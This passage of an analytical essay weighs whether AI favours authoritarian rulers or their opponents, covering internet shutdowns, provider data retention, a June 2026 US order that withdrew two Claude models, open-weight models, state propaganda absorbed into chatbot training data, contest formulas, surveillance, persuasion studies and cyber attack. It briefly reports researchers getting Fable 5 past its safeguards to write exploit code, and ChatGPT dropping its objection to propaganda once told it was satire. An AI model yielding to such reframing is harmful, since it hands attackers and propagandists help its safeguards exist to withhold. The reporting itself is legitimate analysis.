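The governments also block access themselves. According to Global Voices, the free-expression group Article 19 found in February 2026 that Iran's system for controlling the internet relies heavily on Chinese technology, including filtering equipment. Users can often get round a block on particular sites, as many Nepalis did in 2025, but a shutdown is harder to get round. In November 2019 Iran cut almost the whole country off from the global internet for about a week while security forces put down protests over fuel prices.

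An internet shutdown also cuts off access to online AI assistants. It usually comes during a protest, when organisers most need to translate testimony or check a rumour, and the government keeps its own connections open. The shutdown also hurts the ruler, because banks and shops lose business and a security service that uses AI to sort intercepted messages has fewer to sort.

A dissident who has access to an AI assistant must consider who else can read her questions. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, points out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that the law can compel companies controlled by authoritarian countries such as China to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic gave this as a reason not to sell to those companies, but the same laws also endanger the companies' users.

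Foreign suppliers keep records as well. OpenAI could describe the Chinese operator's campaigns in detail only because it could read the operator's requests, and it could read a dissident's too. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. An Iranian exile may reasonably trust an American company with her plans more than she would a Chinese one, but she is also trusting it to keep out hackers working for the Iranian government.

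Police who have an opponent's phone do not need the AI company's help to get the chat history. A history that contains a draft leaflet and a list of meeting places is better evidence than most informers could supply. Courts punish people for much less. Global Voices describes a 15-year-old in southern Russia, Sonya, who wrote the surname of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on a bus stop in a district under surveillance. In June 2026 a court sentenced her to 70 hours of compulsory labour.

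Small risks add up for people who use an assistant every day. Suppose an organiser asks 20 sensitive questions a week, and each has one chance in 10,000 of bringing her to the attention of the police. Over a year, or 1,040 questions, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9999^1,040, or about 10 percent.

In a group of 50 such organisers, the police would notice about five. The ruler's analysts can ask as many questions as they like, so the ruler would keep this advantage even if both sides had the same model.

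### Barriers for rulers

American companies refuse some of what rulers want and ban some of the people who ask for it. But refusing to help with the operation against Takaichi delayed its planners by two weeks at most. Refusals also depend on how the user presents a request. A France 24 investigation cited by Global Voices found that ChatGPT could easily reproduce Iranian propaganda videos starring Lego figures. The chatbot warned the journalist only once that he might be spreading propaganda, and stopped objecting when he said it was satire.

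Bans work better against an organisation than against a single user. Companies from China and other unsupported countries had been reaching Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere, and The Decoder, a technology news site, mentions a growing number of these in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by owners in unsupported regions, wherever the companies operate. An ordinary foreign contractor working for a security ministry would pass this ownership test, although Anthropic could still ban it for what it asks Claude to do.

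Anthropic was also worried about distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. If a Chinese company can do this through a subsidiary, banning the ruler's own staff from using the better model achieves little, because they can use the copy.

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it also restricts sales to Russia and Iran. Some chips get through despite these controls. Global Voices, citing the Russian outlet T-Invariant, reports that a team at Moscow State University under Vladimir Putin's daughter is developing AI for drones and cryptography using Chinese and American grey-market chips and open Western AI technology.

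Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, but running a finished model for a single ministry takes far fewer. Chip controls therefore do more to stop a ruler from building his own frontier model than to stop his police from using someone else's to sort messages. They reduce his lead over his opponents mainly in the most advanced AI, which his opponents don't have anyway.

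A weak domestic AI industry need not hold a ruler back much if he can use foreign models. Hegemon, a newsletter on AI and autocracy, argues that most autocracies will have to rent frontier AI from abroad, which leaves them dependent on whoever can cut off their access.

### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 a letter from the US government led to the worldwide withdrawal of two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The two shared one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack.

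Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, reported that Amazon shared its findings with the Trump administration and that this made the White House worry about China's access. RANE describes the technique as a way into Mythos 5, but Anthropic says it worked on Fable 5 and exposed none of the abilities that only Mythos has.

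Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The order required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

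The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. The Anthropic letter covered every foreigner in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented. Some observers suspected that the administration was targeting Anthropic, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February.

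Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that one narrow weakness was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several weaker models also found them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese supplier.

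On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

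The order applied equally to a Russian dissident in Vilnius and an officer of the Russian security service. Most exile groups lost little during the 19 days without the newest model because they could still use the previous one. A longer order, or one that covered every American model, would hurt these groups more than it would hurt the Chinese government, which has its own suppliers.

### Approved customers

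OpenAI also restricted its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, releasing it on 26 June only to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). There were about 20 of these customers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*).

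In July the American broadcaster CNBC reported that the White House had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

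Leicht's *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, argues that developers comply with official requests that have no clear legal basis. They worry about what the administration would do if they refused, and some are alarmed by their own products. Leicht expects governments to keep tightening control, because companies can only promise that theft or misuse is unlikely, and security officials want stronger assurances.

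By November 2026, companies were selling their general-purpose models openly but reserving versions with fewer safeguards for customers they had vetted. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 generally on 9 November. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some business customers through a security product. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. On 17 November, OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as a model for complex professional work.

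An underground movement would struggle to pass such a check, since it may have no legal registration and cannot hand over its members' names. It can still benefit from what approved users do. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as highly severe, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. A journalist in Tehran who updates Firefox becomes a little harder to hack, and any security service that was exploiting one of the fixed flaws can no longer use it against updated browsers.

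The approval system could matter more in a country that has its own frontier developers. A government that sees each model up to 30 days early, and has a say in who gets it next, could use this to gain a head start over its domestic opponents. In the United States, Anthropic described the organisations that regained Mythos 5 in June as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, which suggests that the government's stated purpose was its real one. But an elected leader who wanted to give his allies better AI than the opposition would already have much of the system he needed to do so.

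### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models avoid most of these barriers. Once a user has copied one to her own machine, no company can close her account or read her questions, and the model keeps working during an internet shutdown.

An opponent who relies on an open-weight model gives up some quality. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of CNBC's reporting, says that independent tests put it close to the best American models and ahead of them on some measures. Test scores may overstate how well a model does the work a movement needs, such as translating testimony from a minority language.

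The gap could widen if developers stop publishing the weights of their best models. Alibaba, whose Qwen models have been among the most downloaded, did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, which it launched on 16 November. Leicht also expects pressure for legal limits, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards with further training. An American ban would not remove the copies people already have or apply to Chinese developers. The Chinese government could stop its developers from publishing weights, but it would lose some influence abroad.

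The cost of running a model depends mostly on its size. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with about 27 billion parameters, on his laptop. With a common form of compression that stores each parameter in half a byte, the model needs about 13.5 gigabytes of memory. At the same compression, a model with a trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K2, would need about 500 gigabytes, and therefore a server with perhaps eight data-centre chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,000 a month if run continuously. An exile group could afford an evening's use for about $100, but a dissident at home can usually run only a model that fits on a laptop.

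Paying a company for each use is often cheaper. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In November, Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, and Qwen4-Max cost $1.50 and $4.50. Take the 30,000 government contracts that would occupy one volunteer for nearly four years. If each is 2,000 tokens long and the model writes a 200-token note on it, the cost is

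- 60 × $8 + 6 × $40, or $720, with Fable 5.2;
- 60 × $1.50 + 6 × $4.50, or $117, with Qwen4-Max.

A security service that screens ten million messages a day would pay about $1,725 a day for Qwen4-Max, or about $630,000 a year, assuming 100 tokens per message and five per verdict. A government can easily afford that, but hardly any opposition movement could, and a movement wouldn't have ten million intercepted messages to screen. The ruler's greater computing power matters most in tasks like this, where the result depends on volume.

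Open-weight models mainly give dissidents privacy, while rulers gain a model that no foreign company can withdraw and that their engineers can train to do what ChatGPT refuses to do. The Chinese operator's claim that local teams had tried DeepSeek and Qwen is consistent with this, and a Russian agency that dislikes GigaChat can download the same models. Dissidents can retrain a model too, but fewer of their problems come from refusals, because commercial assistants already do most of what a movement needs, such as translation, legal drafting and reading contracts.

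### State propaganda in chatbots' answers

Two people with equally capable assistants may still get different accounts of the same government if they use different languages. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated this in six studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. One was the experiment in which a few thousand items of Chinese state news shifted Llama 2's answers.

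The researchers first searched the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers use to train language models, for five-word sequences that also appeared in news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, which is 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. The sociologist Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that newspapers, apps and ordinary web pages copy the official wording until it looks like part of the general conversation.

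Commercial developers do not reveal their training data, so the researchers tested indirectly whether it included state media. They gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed them correctly 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general web, which suggests they had learned from state media.

Researchers asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons, where chance would give about half. Questions from real users produced the same pattern, as did questions about Russia and North Korea.

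The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models gave answers in the local language that were more favourable to the government than their answers in English. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press may also have less online text overall, which could affect the answers. The Llama 2 experiment is stronger evidence of causation because the researchers added the propaganda themselves, but it used one old model.

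*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models, American and Chinese, leaned more towards China's side of disputes with the United States in Mandarin than in English. This difference therefore probably comes from the Chinese text they are all trained on rather than from each developer's policy.

A government may not have to do anything new to benefit. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that Waight and colleagues suspect the effect is a by-product of training but fear that states will start to exploit it. States can also exploit assistants that search the web before answering. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembled 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages and found that when a model draws on state media aimed at foreigners, its answers differ even more between languages.

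These results do not show that chatbots make citizens more loyal. An answer can be more favourable to a government in Chinese than in English and still be critical in both languages. in.gr's *Ο κρυφός τρόπος με τον οποίο οι δικτατορίες διαμορφώνουν όσα σου λέει*, a Greek summary of an article in the American magazine Vox, mentions a test by the journalist Kelsey Piper in which ChatGPT often took anti-authoritarian positions and gave information about protest, even when she asked in Chinese. A slightly biased ChatGPT could still be the most critical source available to a citizen who otherwise sees only state television.

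Chinese assistants are a more direct problem, because their developers have to follow the government's censorship rules. These assistants sometimes adopt the state's framing instead of refusing to answer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports results from 21,708 trials on models that can interpret images as well as text. Explicit refusals made up 4.1 percent of the answers, and 10.9 percent adopted the state's framing. The framing appeared in 15.98 percent of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.85 percent of answers to English ones. Refusals were slightly rarer in Chinese, so the difference between the languages came from the content of the answers.

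When a chatbot refuses a question, users can tell that the subject is sensitive and look elsewhere, but they get no such warning when it repeats the official version without saying so. This bias does little harm to an organiser who wants a contract checked or a phone encrypted, and she can ask political questions in English if she knows it. Citizens who have not yet turned against the ruler are more likely to take the answer at face value, and an opposition movement has to win many of them over.

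### Who ends up with better access

The ruler's advantage is greatest over opponents within reach of his police. Dissidents in China can use excellent models, so his advantage there has little to do with model quality. But they use these models under their own names, and the ruler can retrain the models on files they will never see. Russians and Iranians who oppose their governments also have to get around foreign suppliers' restrictions on use in their countries. In all three countries, the ruler can cut off internet access during a protest.

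A rival within the regime may have access to the country's best AI through his ministry, but the engineers who run it can read his queries. If he were plotting against the leader, he would be safer using a small model on a private laptop, as other dissidents would be.

Exiles often have better models than the government they oppose. An Iranian group in Germany can buy Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra openly, while Iran's ministries have to evade the suppliers' rules or use open-weight models that are a few months behind. Chinese exiles have a smaller lead, because Chinese companies make models close to the best available. Exiles and their foreign supporters can also rent large servers and work without fear of a raid. They can do AI work for people at home, who then need only a safe way to send documents out and get the results back. The ruler's police can attack that channel, and an internet shutdown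 closes it.

The gap in AI access between governments and their opponents is already small for routine work. Translating a statement or summarising a court file does not require the best model, so a four-month lag makes little difference to either side. In countries where suppliers offer their assistants, opponents can buy the same one as the government for the same monthly fee. The lag matters more for long, difficult tasks that only the newest models can do. Exiles have the advantage in these tasks as long as American companies are willing and allowed to sell to them.

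## Whether equal access leaves the balance unchanged

If a ruler and his opponents have the same AI assistant and use it equally well, their gains might cancel out, as they did when both parties tripled their letters to voters. Whether they cancel out depends on how AI adds to each side's strength and how strength determines who wins.

### Two formulas for a contest

Economists use contest functions, which turn two sides' strengths into their chances of winning, to study wars, lawsuits, advertising and election campaigns. The most common one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock and depends on the ratio of the two strengths. If R is the ruler's strength and C is the challenger's, then

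challenger's chance = C / (R + C).

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argued that the difference between the strengths may matter instead. His formula is

challenger's chance = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (R − C))),

where e is about 2.718 and k is the sensitivity, or how much each unit of difference counts.

Suppose, for illustration, that the ruler has a strength of 9, the challenger has a strength of 1, and k is 0.25. The table shows the challenger's chance of winning after AI changes these strengths in various ways.

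| What AI does | Ruler's and challenger's strength | Challenger's chance, ratio form | Challenger's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 and 1 | 10% | 12% |
| Triples both | 27 and 3 | 10% | 0.25% |
| Adds 5 to both | 14 and 6 | 30% | 12% |
| Triples only the ruler's | 27 and 1 | 3.6% | 0.15% |

If AI triples both sides' strength, the challenger's chance stays the same in the ratio form, because 27 to 3 is the same ratio as 9 to 1. In the difference form, the challenger's chance almost disappears, because the gap grows from 8 to 24. If AI instead adds 5 to each side, the gap stays at 8 and the chance in the difference form stays at 12 percent. In the ratio form, the challenger's chance triples, because the ruler is now only a little over twice as strong. Equal access can therefore help the ruler, help the challenger or make no difference.

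Economists often raise both strengths in the ratio form to a power, and tripling both sides' strength leaves their chances unchanged whatever the power. A higher power gives the stronger side a larger advantage. With a power of 2 the challenger starts with about a 1 percent chance, and with a power of 0.5 he starts with a 25 percent chance. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with a power above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with a power below 1 "poor-rewarding".

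The difference form's result is more fragile because it assumes that a unit of strength counts for as much as before. AI might triple both sides' leaflets and reports but make each one a third as effective, because readers have limited time. The sensitivity would then fall to about 0.083, and the challenger would be back at 12 percent.

A growing gap may also lead the challenger to give up. Hirshleifer showed that in the difference form the side with less to gain may do best by putting in no effort, which never happens in the ratio form. In the example, one more unit of strength raises the challenger's chance by about three percentage points before AI. After AI has tripled both sides' strength, one more unit adds less than a tenth of a point, so an organiser who has to risk prison to supply it has much less reason to do so.

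Political contests can also end in stalemate, which leaves the ruler in office. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes a version of the ratio form that allows for draws by adding a constant to the bottom of the fraction. If the challenger's strength is 1, the ruler's is 9 and the constant is 10, the challenger wins 5 percent of contests, the ruler wins 45 percent, and half end in a draw. Tripling both strengths raises the challenger's chance to 7.5 percent and reduces draws to a quarter of all contests. Here AI helps the challenger a little even though it multiplies both sides' strengths equally, because fewer contests end in a draw.

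It is hard to know which formula fits a struggle between a ruler and his opponents. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit clashes on an open battlefield with full information. He expected the difference form to apply where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. An opposition with exiles abroad and supporters who hide their opinions seems closer to the difference form. But that form gives a very weak side almost no chance, and Ceauşescu's opponents looked far weaker than he did a week before he died.

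Hwang (2012) built a formula that includes both forms and fitted it to data on battles. In another version of the paper, which used battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, Hwang noted no consensus on which form was more realistic. Battles are also a poor guide to uprisings, in which soldiers may change sides. Researchers can use the formulas to work out what follows from an assumption about AI, but not to forecast whether a particular ruler will fall.

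### What AI has to be combined with

A side's strength in a contest depends on many inputs. Jia and colleagues give the example of an advertising campaign, whose strength comes from writers, directors, film crews and equipment. AI is one more input, and two sides with the same model may have very different resources to combine it with.

A ruler can combine AI with data on citizens, computing power, police and control of the media. These resources tend to make AI more useful, since a model that reads files quickly is useless to a group that has no files. Freedom from legal limits has a similar effect. Russia's law on biometric data exempts the security services, while an exile group in Germany has to follow European data-protection law when it compiles files on Russian officials.

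Challengers depend more on numbers, secrecy, credibility and outside help, and AI supplies little of any of these. An AI assistant can draft an appeal to a foreign parliament but cannot make the parliament act. It is more useful for office work that a movement without staff could not otherwise do. This help is closer to adding a fixed amount of strength than to multiplying the strength the movement already has.

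It is therefore plausible that AI multiplies the ruler's strength but only adds to the challenger's. Suppose it triples the ruler's strength from 9 to 27 and raises the challenger's by 5, from 1 to 6. In the ratio form, the challenger's chance rises from 10 to 18 percent, although the ruler has gained more than three times as much strength. In the difference form, it falls from 12 percent to about 0.5 percent. Two researchers who agree on what AI does for each side could still disagree about whom it helps if they use different forms.

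In some contests, the challenger has the same model as the ruler but nothing useful to combine it with, so he is no better off than he would be without it. The ruler's strength triples while the challenger's stays at 1, which gives the challenger 3.6 percent in the ratio form.

### Surveillance and evasion

Surveillance comes closest to this last case. An AI assistant can help an organiser be more careful, but it cannot give her cameras or remove her from records the state already holds. Global Voices reports that merged databases let governments reconstruct people's past movements, contacts and political activity. Yuri, a pensioner in the Russian city of Astrakhan, wrote "No to War" on buildings in red marker. The authorities identified him from surveillance footage, and he received three years of restricted freedom.

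Stored records also give the ruler an advantage over time. If the police keep this year's recordings, they can search them again with next year's model. A person who wants to stay hidden therefore has to be careful enough today to evade software that doesn't exist yet. Having the same model next year won't let her change what was already recorded. False alarms limit how much the police learn from such searches, but less so when the police are trying to identify who was at a known incident.

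How much this hurts the opposition depends on the size of the group that needs secrecy. Suppose each member of an underground group has a 2 percent chance per month of being identified by the police. AI triples the risk to 6 percent, and an assistant's advice on security halves it to 3 percent. If the risks are independent, the chance that the police identify at least one member in a month is

- for a group of 30, 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 percent, before AI, and 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60 percent, after it;
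- for three plotters, about 6 percent before AI and 9 percent after it.

On these assumptions, better surveillance does the most damage to medium-sized organised groups, which a movement needs to plan protests and negotiate with the government. A crowd of 200,000 does not depend on secrecy. A palace plot may involve very few people, although the ruler watches each of them far more closely than he watches an ordinary citizen.

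### Persuasion

Both sides also need to win people over, and there is good evidence that AI does this better than skilled humans, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human who argued for it, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

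AI moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did. The human persuaders all did worse, even with cash bonuses and, for some, time to prepare.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | Points behind AI |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
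| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but did not significantly improve their results. Their disadvantage disappeared only when the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and shortened its messages from nearly 300 words to about 55. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed.

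The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on donations about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. A single conversation may therefore matter most shortly before a vote or a protest. The researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. If so, the side that can keep talking to people would have an advantage.

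Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways that persuasive AI could concentrate power. Well-funded actors may have better access to it, and even with equal access, the companies that build the models can decide which positions they will argue for. Chinese developers have to follow the state's censorship rules, so in China much of that power belongs to the government. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

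The experiments did not pit one AI against another over the same person, so they leave open what happens when both sides use the same model. A simple calculation suggests that a lot depends on who can reach people. Suppose the ruler can start a conversation with 50 of every 100 citizens and the opposition with five. Suppose also that each conversation moves a person 7 points with human persuaders and 13 with AI, and that opposing effects cancel out. The ruler's average net gain across the population is then

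- 7 × (0.50 − 0.05), or about 3.2 points, with human persuaders on both sides;
- 13 × (0.50 − 0.05), or about 5.9 points, with AI on both sides.

AI could also let the opposition hold far more conversations than its volunteers have time for. But on these numbers, the opposition would have to reach about 26 people in every 100, five times as many as before, to return to the original gap. A better model will not let it reach that many people if the ruler blocks its website and accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in ordinary politics, the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive the message is.

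The ruler may gain less than this. The participants were paid volunteers who discussed policy with a stranger and had nothing to fear from disagreeing. A citizen who is afraid of the government may only pretend to agree with its chatbot, as he would with an official. People may also trust a friend who opposes the government more than any chatbot, and the experiments did not test persuaders whom the participants already knew.

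The ruler also has an advantage if he is willing to lie. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. An opposition can lie too, but it has more to lose if people find out, because it needs them to believe its testimony and videos.

### Cyber attack and defence

A ruler wants to break into his opponents' phones, and some opponents want to break into his ministries' computers. *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, ChinaTalk's interview with a former White House adviser, describes AI as automating the search for unknown software flaws and speeding up intrusions. Defenders can also use AI to find these flaws and fix them before attackers exploit them.

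*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of mathematical models of conflict, describes Tullock's ratio form as well suited to cybersecurity spending, because that spending has diminishing returns. If that is right, AI that multiplies attack and defence equally should leave the odds unchanged. But software flaws are an unusual target, because attackers and defenders search for the same ones.

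A program might have 100 serious flaws. Before AI, its developer finds and fixes 30, and an attacker finds ten at random, of which about seven are still open. Suppose both sides then get a model that finds 90. If each side finds a different random selection, about nine of the attacker's 90 flaws are still open, slightly more than before. If the model leads both sides to the same 90, the developer can fix every flaw the attacker would find. Equal access can therefore favour defence, provided that the developer looks first and users install the update. Someone whose old phone no longer receives updates is exposed to all 90 flaws the attacker finds.

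Many opponents of authoritarian governments may own old phones and have nobody to maintain them, while a ministry can pay for new equipment and technical staff. Developers also reserve their least restricted hacking models for customers they have vetted, and an underground group is unlikely to be one of them.

An attacker can choose where to attack, while a defender has to protect everything, and this can hurt either side. The police may be able to identify a movement's members from one careless member's phone, and hackers may need only one careless official's password to get into a government system. In 2021 the Cyber Partisans, Belarusian hackers opposed to President Lukashenko, claimed to have copied police and passport databases, though they had no army and little money. AI should make such attacks possible for more people.

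The two sides are less equal in what they can do after a break-in. Police who obtain a membership list can arrest the people on it the same day. Hackers who obtain a police database can expose officers or publish evidence of corruption, but they need journalists to report the material and citizens or officials to act on it. In Belarus, Lukashenko remained in power after hackers obtained police databases.

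### Rival states

A difference in AI may matter more between two rival states than between a ruler and a student group, because both states have armies, data centres and spies. In the difference form, if both states have a strength of 10, an extra 5 for one of them raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 78 percent. Hirshleifer likewise thought an army gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger.

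Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden's White House on AI, argues that AI could give authoritarian governments new tools for surveillance and repression. He wants the United States to build a lead over China and use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. Restricting the sale of advanced chips is one way to get that lead. GZERO Media also reports that he thinks China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control AI.

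In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan says that more computing power gives the United States time rather than safety, and that its advantage will disappear unless the government also has enough energy, enforces the chip controls and puts AI to use. He compares AI to the tank, which a country could invent and still fail to use well. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby similarly suggests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on who puts AI to work across the economy. Within a country, too, a ministry and an opposition movement with the same AI subscription do not benefit equally if only one of them has learned to use it.

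Democracies once expected another advantage over authoritarian rivals because they thought tight political control would stifle invention. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) argues that China has become a serious technological competitor while keeping that control. In an earlier book with Andrew Imbrie, Buchanan called the idea that AI naturally favours autocracies too fatalistic, according to Democracy Digest.

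An American lead over China would not by itself help Chinese dissidents. Even with the second-best AI in the world, their government could have far more data, computing power and police than the dissidents do. Foreign powers removed few of the rulers in Svolik's count, so a rival state with better AI threatens most rulers less than their own colleagues do. The rival's lead could still endanger a ruler indirectly, if the rival gives exiles access to its best models or if a lost war turns the ruler's generals against him.

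### When a short lead is enough

Opponents often get equal access late. Open-weight models lag frontier models by four months, which is longer than many election campaigns and far longer than a coup. A ruler with early or exclusive access to a frontier model could have an even longer lead over his domestic opponents.

A temporary lead in AI matters little if the challenger's chance of success later returns to its earlier level. Suppose a challenger has a 10 percent chance of removing the ruler each year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one success is about 65 percent. Now suppose the ruler has better AI for the first two years, and this cuts the challenger's annual chance to 3.6 percent. If the annual chance returns to 10 percent once the challenger catches up, the ten-year chance is still about 60 percent.

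The result is very different if the ruler uses those two years to imprison the opposition's leaders, replace independent judges, take over the last critical television station or purge rivals from the army. If these changes hold the challenger's yearly chance of success at 3.6 percent for the whole ten years, the chance of succeeding at some point in that time falls to about 31 percent, even though both sides have had the same AI for the last eight. Stalin reached a similar turning point without AI when none of his allies could threaten him any longer, and he no longer needed the advantage that had got him there.

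This partly explains the urgency of current debates. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says democracies have only a limited time to set the terms of competition with China, and calls for the United States and its allies to stay ahead. Anthropic sells frontier models and would benefit commercially from some ways of holding back Chinese competitors. Penguin Random House's description of *The Bitter Struggle* (2026), Buchanan's new book with Tantum Collins, similarly suggests that the next few years may decide the next few decades. Puel's *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026) focuses on elected leaders, and warns that anger at AI could bring to power people who would use AI for total domination.

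None of them can name a ruler who has used a lead in AI to lock in his power. A leader may not realise he has a lead, or may take so long to use it that his opponents catch up. Many of the steps that would make a lead permanent, such as dismissing judges, don't require AI.

A short lead in AI can also help challengers, who may need it for less time than rulers do. An opposition that wins an election or brings down a government in a week has removed the ruler even if it then loses its advantage. A general who has a better model than anyone else in the capital for a few weeks might be able to plan a coup without telling his staff, but he would still need soldiers to follow him when he launched it.

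## Whether AI frees a ruler from people who can refuse

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They wanted the KGB's Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament building, where their opponents had gathered. Alpha Group's officers refused, and the coup collapsed after three days. Ceauşescu fell after his army stopped obeying him, and Sheikh Hasina fell after soldiers and officials abandoned her.

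Workers can also refuse to cooperate with a ruler. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* cites the political scientist Eva Bellin, who argues that differences in civil society explain why the Arab Spring led to democracy in Tunisia but not in Egypt. Tunisia's General Labour Union was strong and independent enough to push the new government towards democracy, while Egypt's rulers had repressed or bought off such groups. Tunisia's democracy lasted about a decade, until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021.

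A ruler whose orders need fewer people gives fewer people the chance to refuse. Suppose an order needs five people, each 80 percent likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

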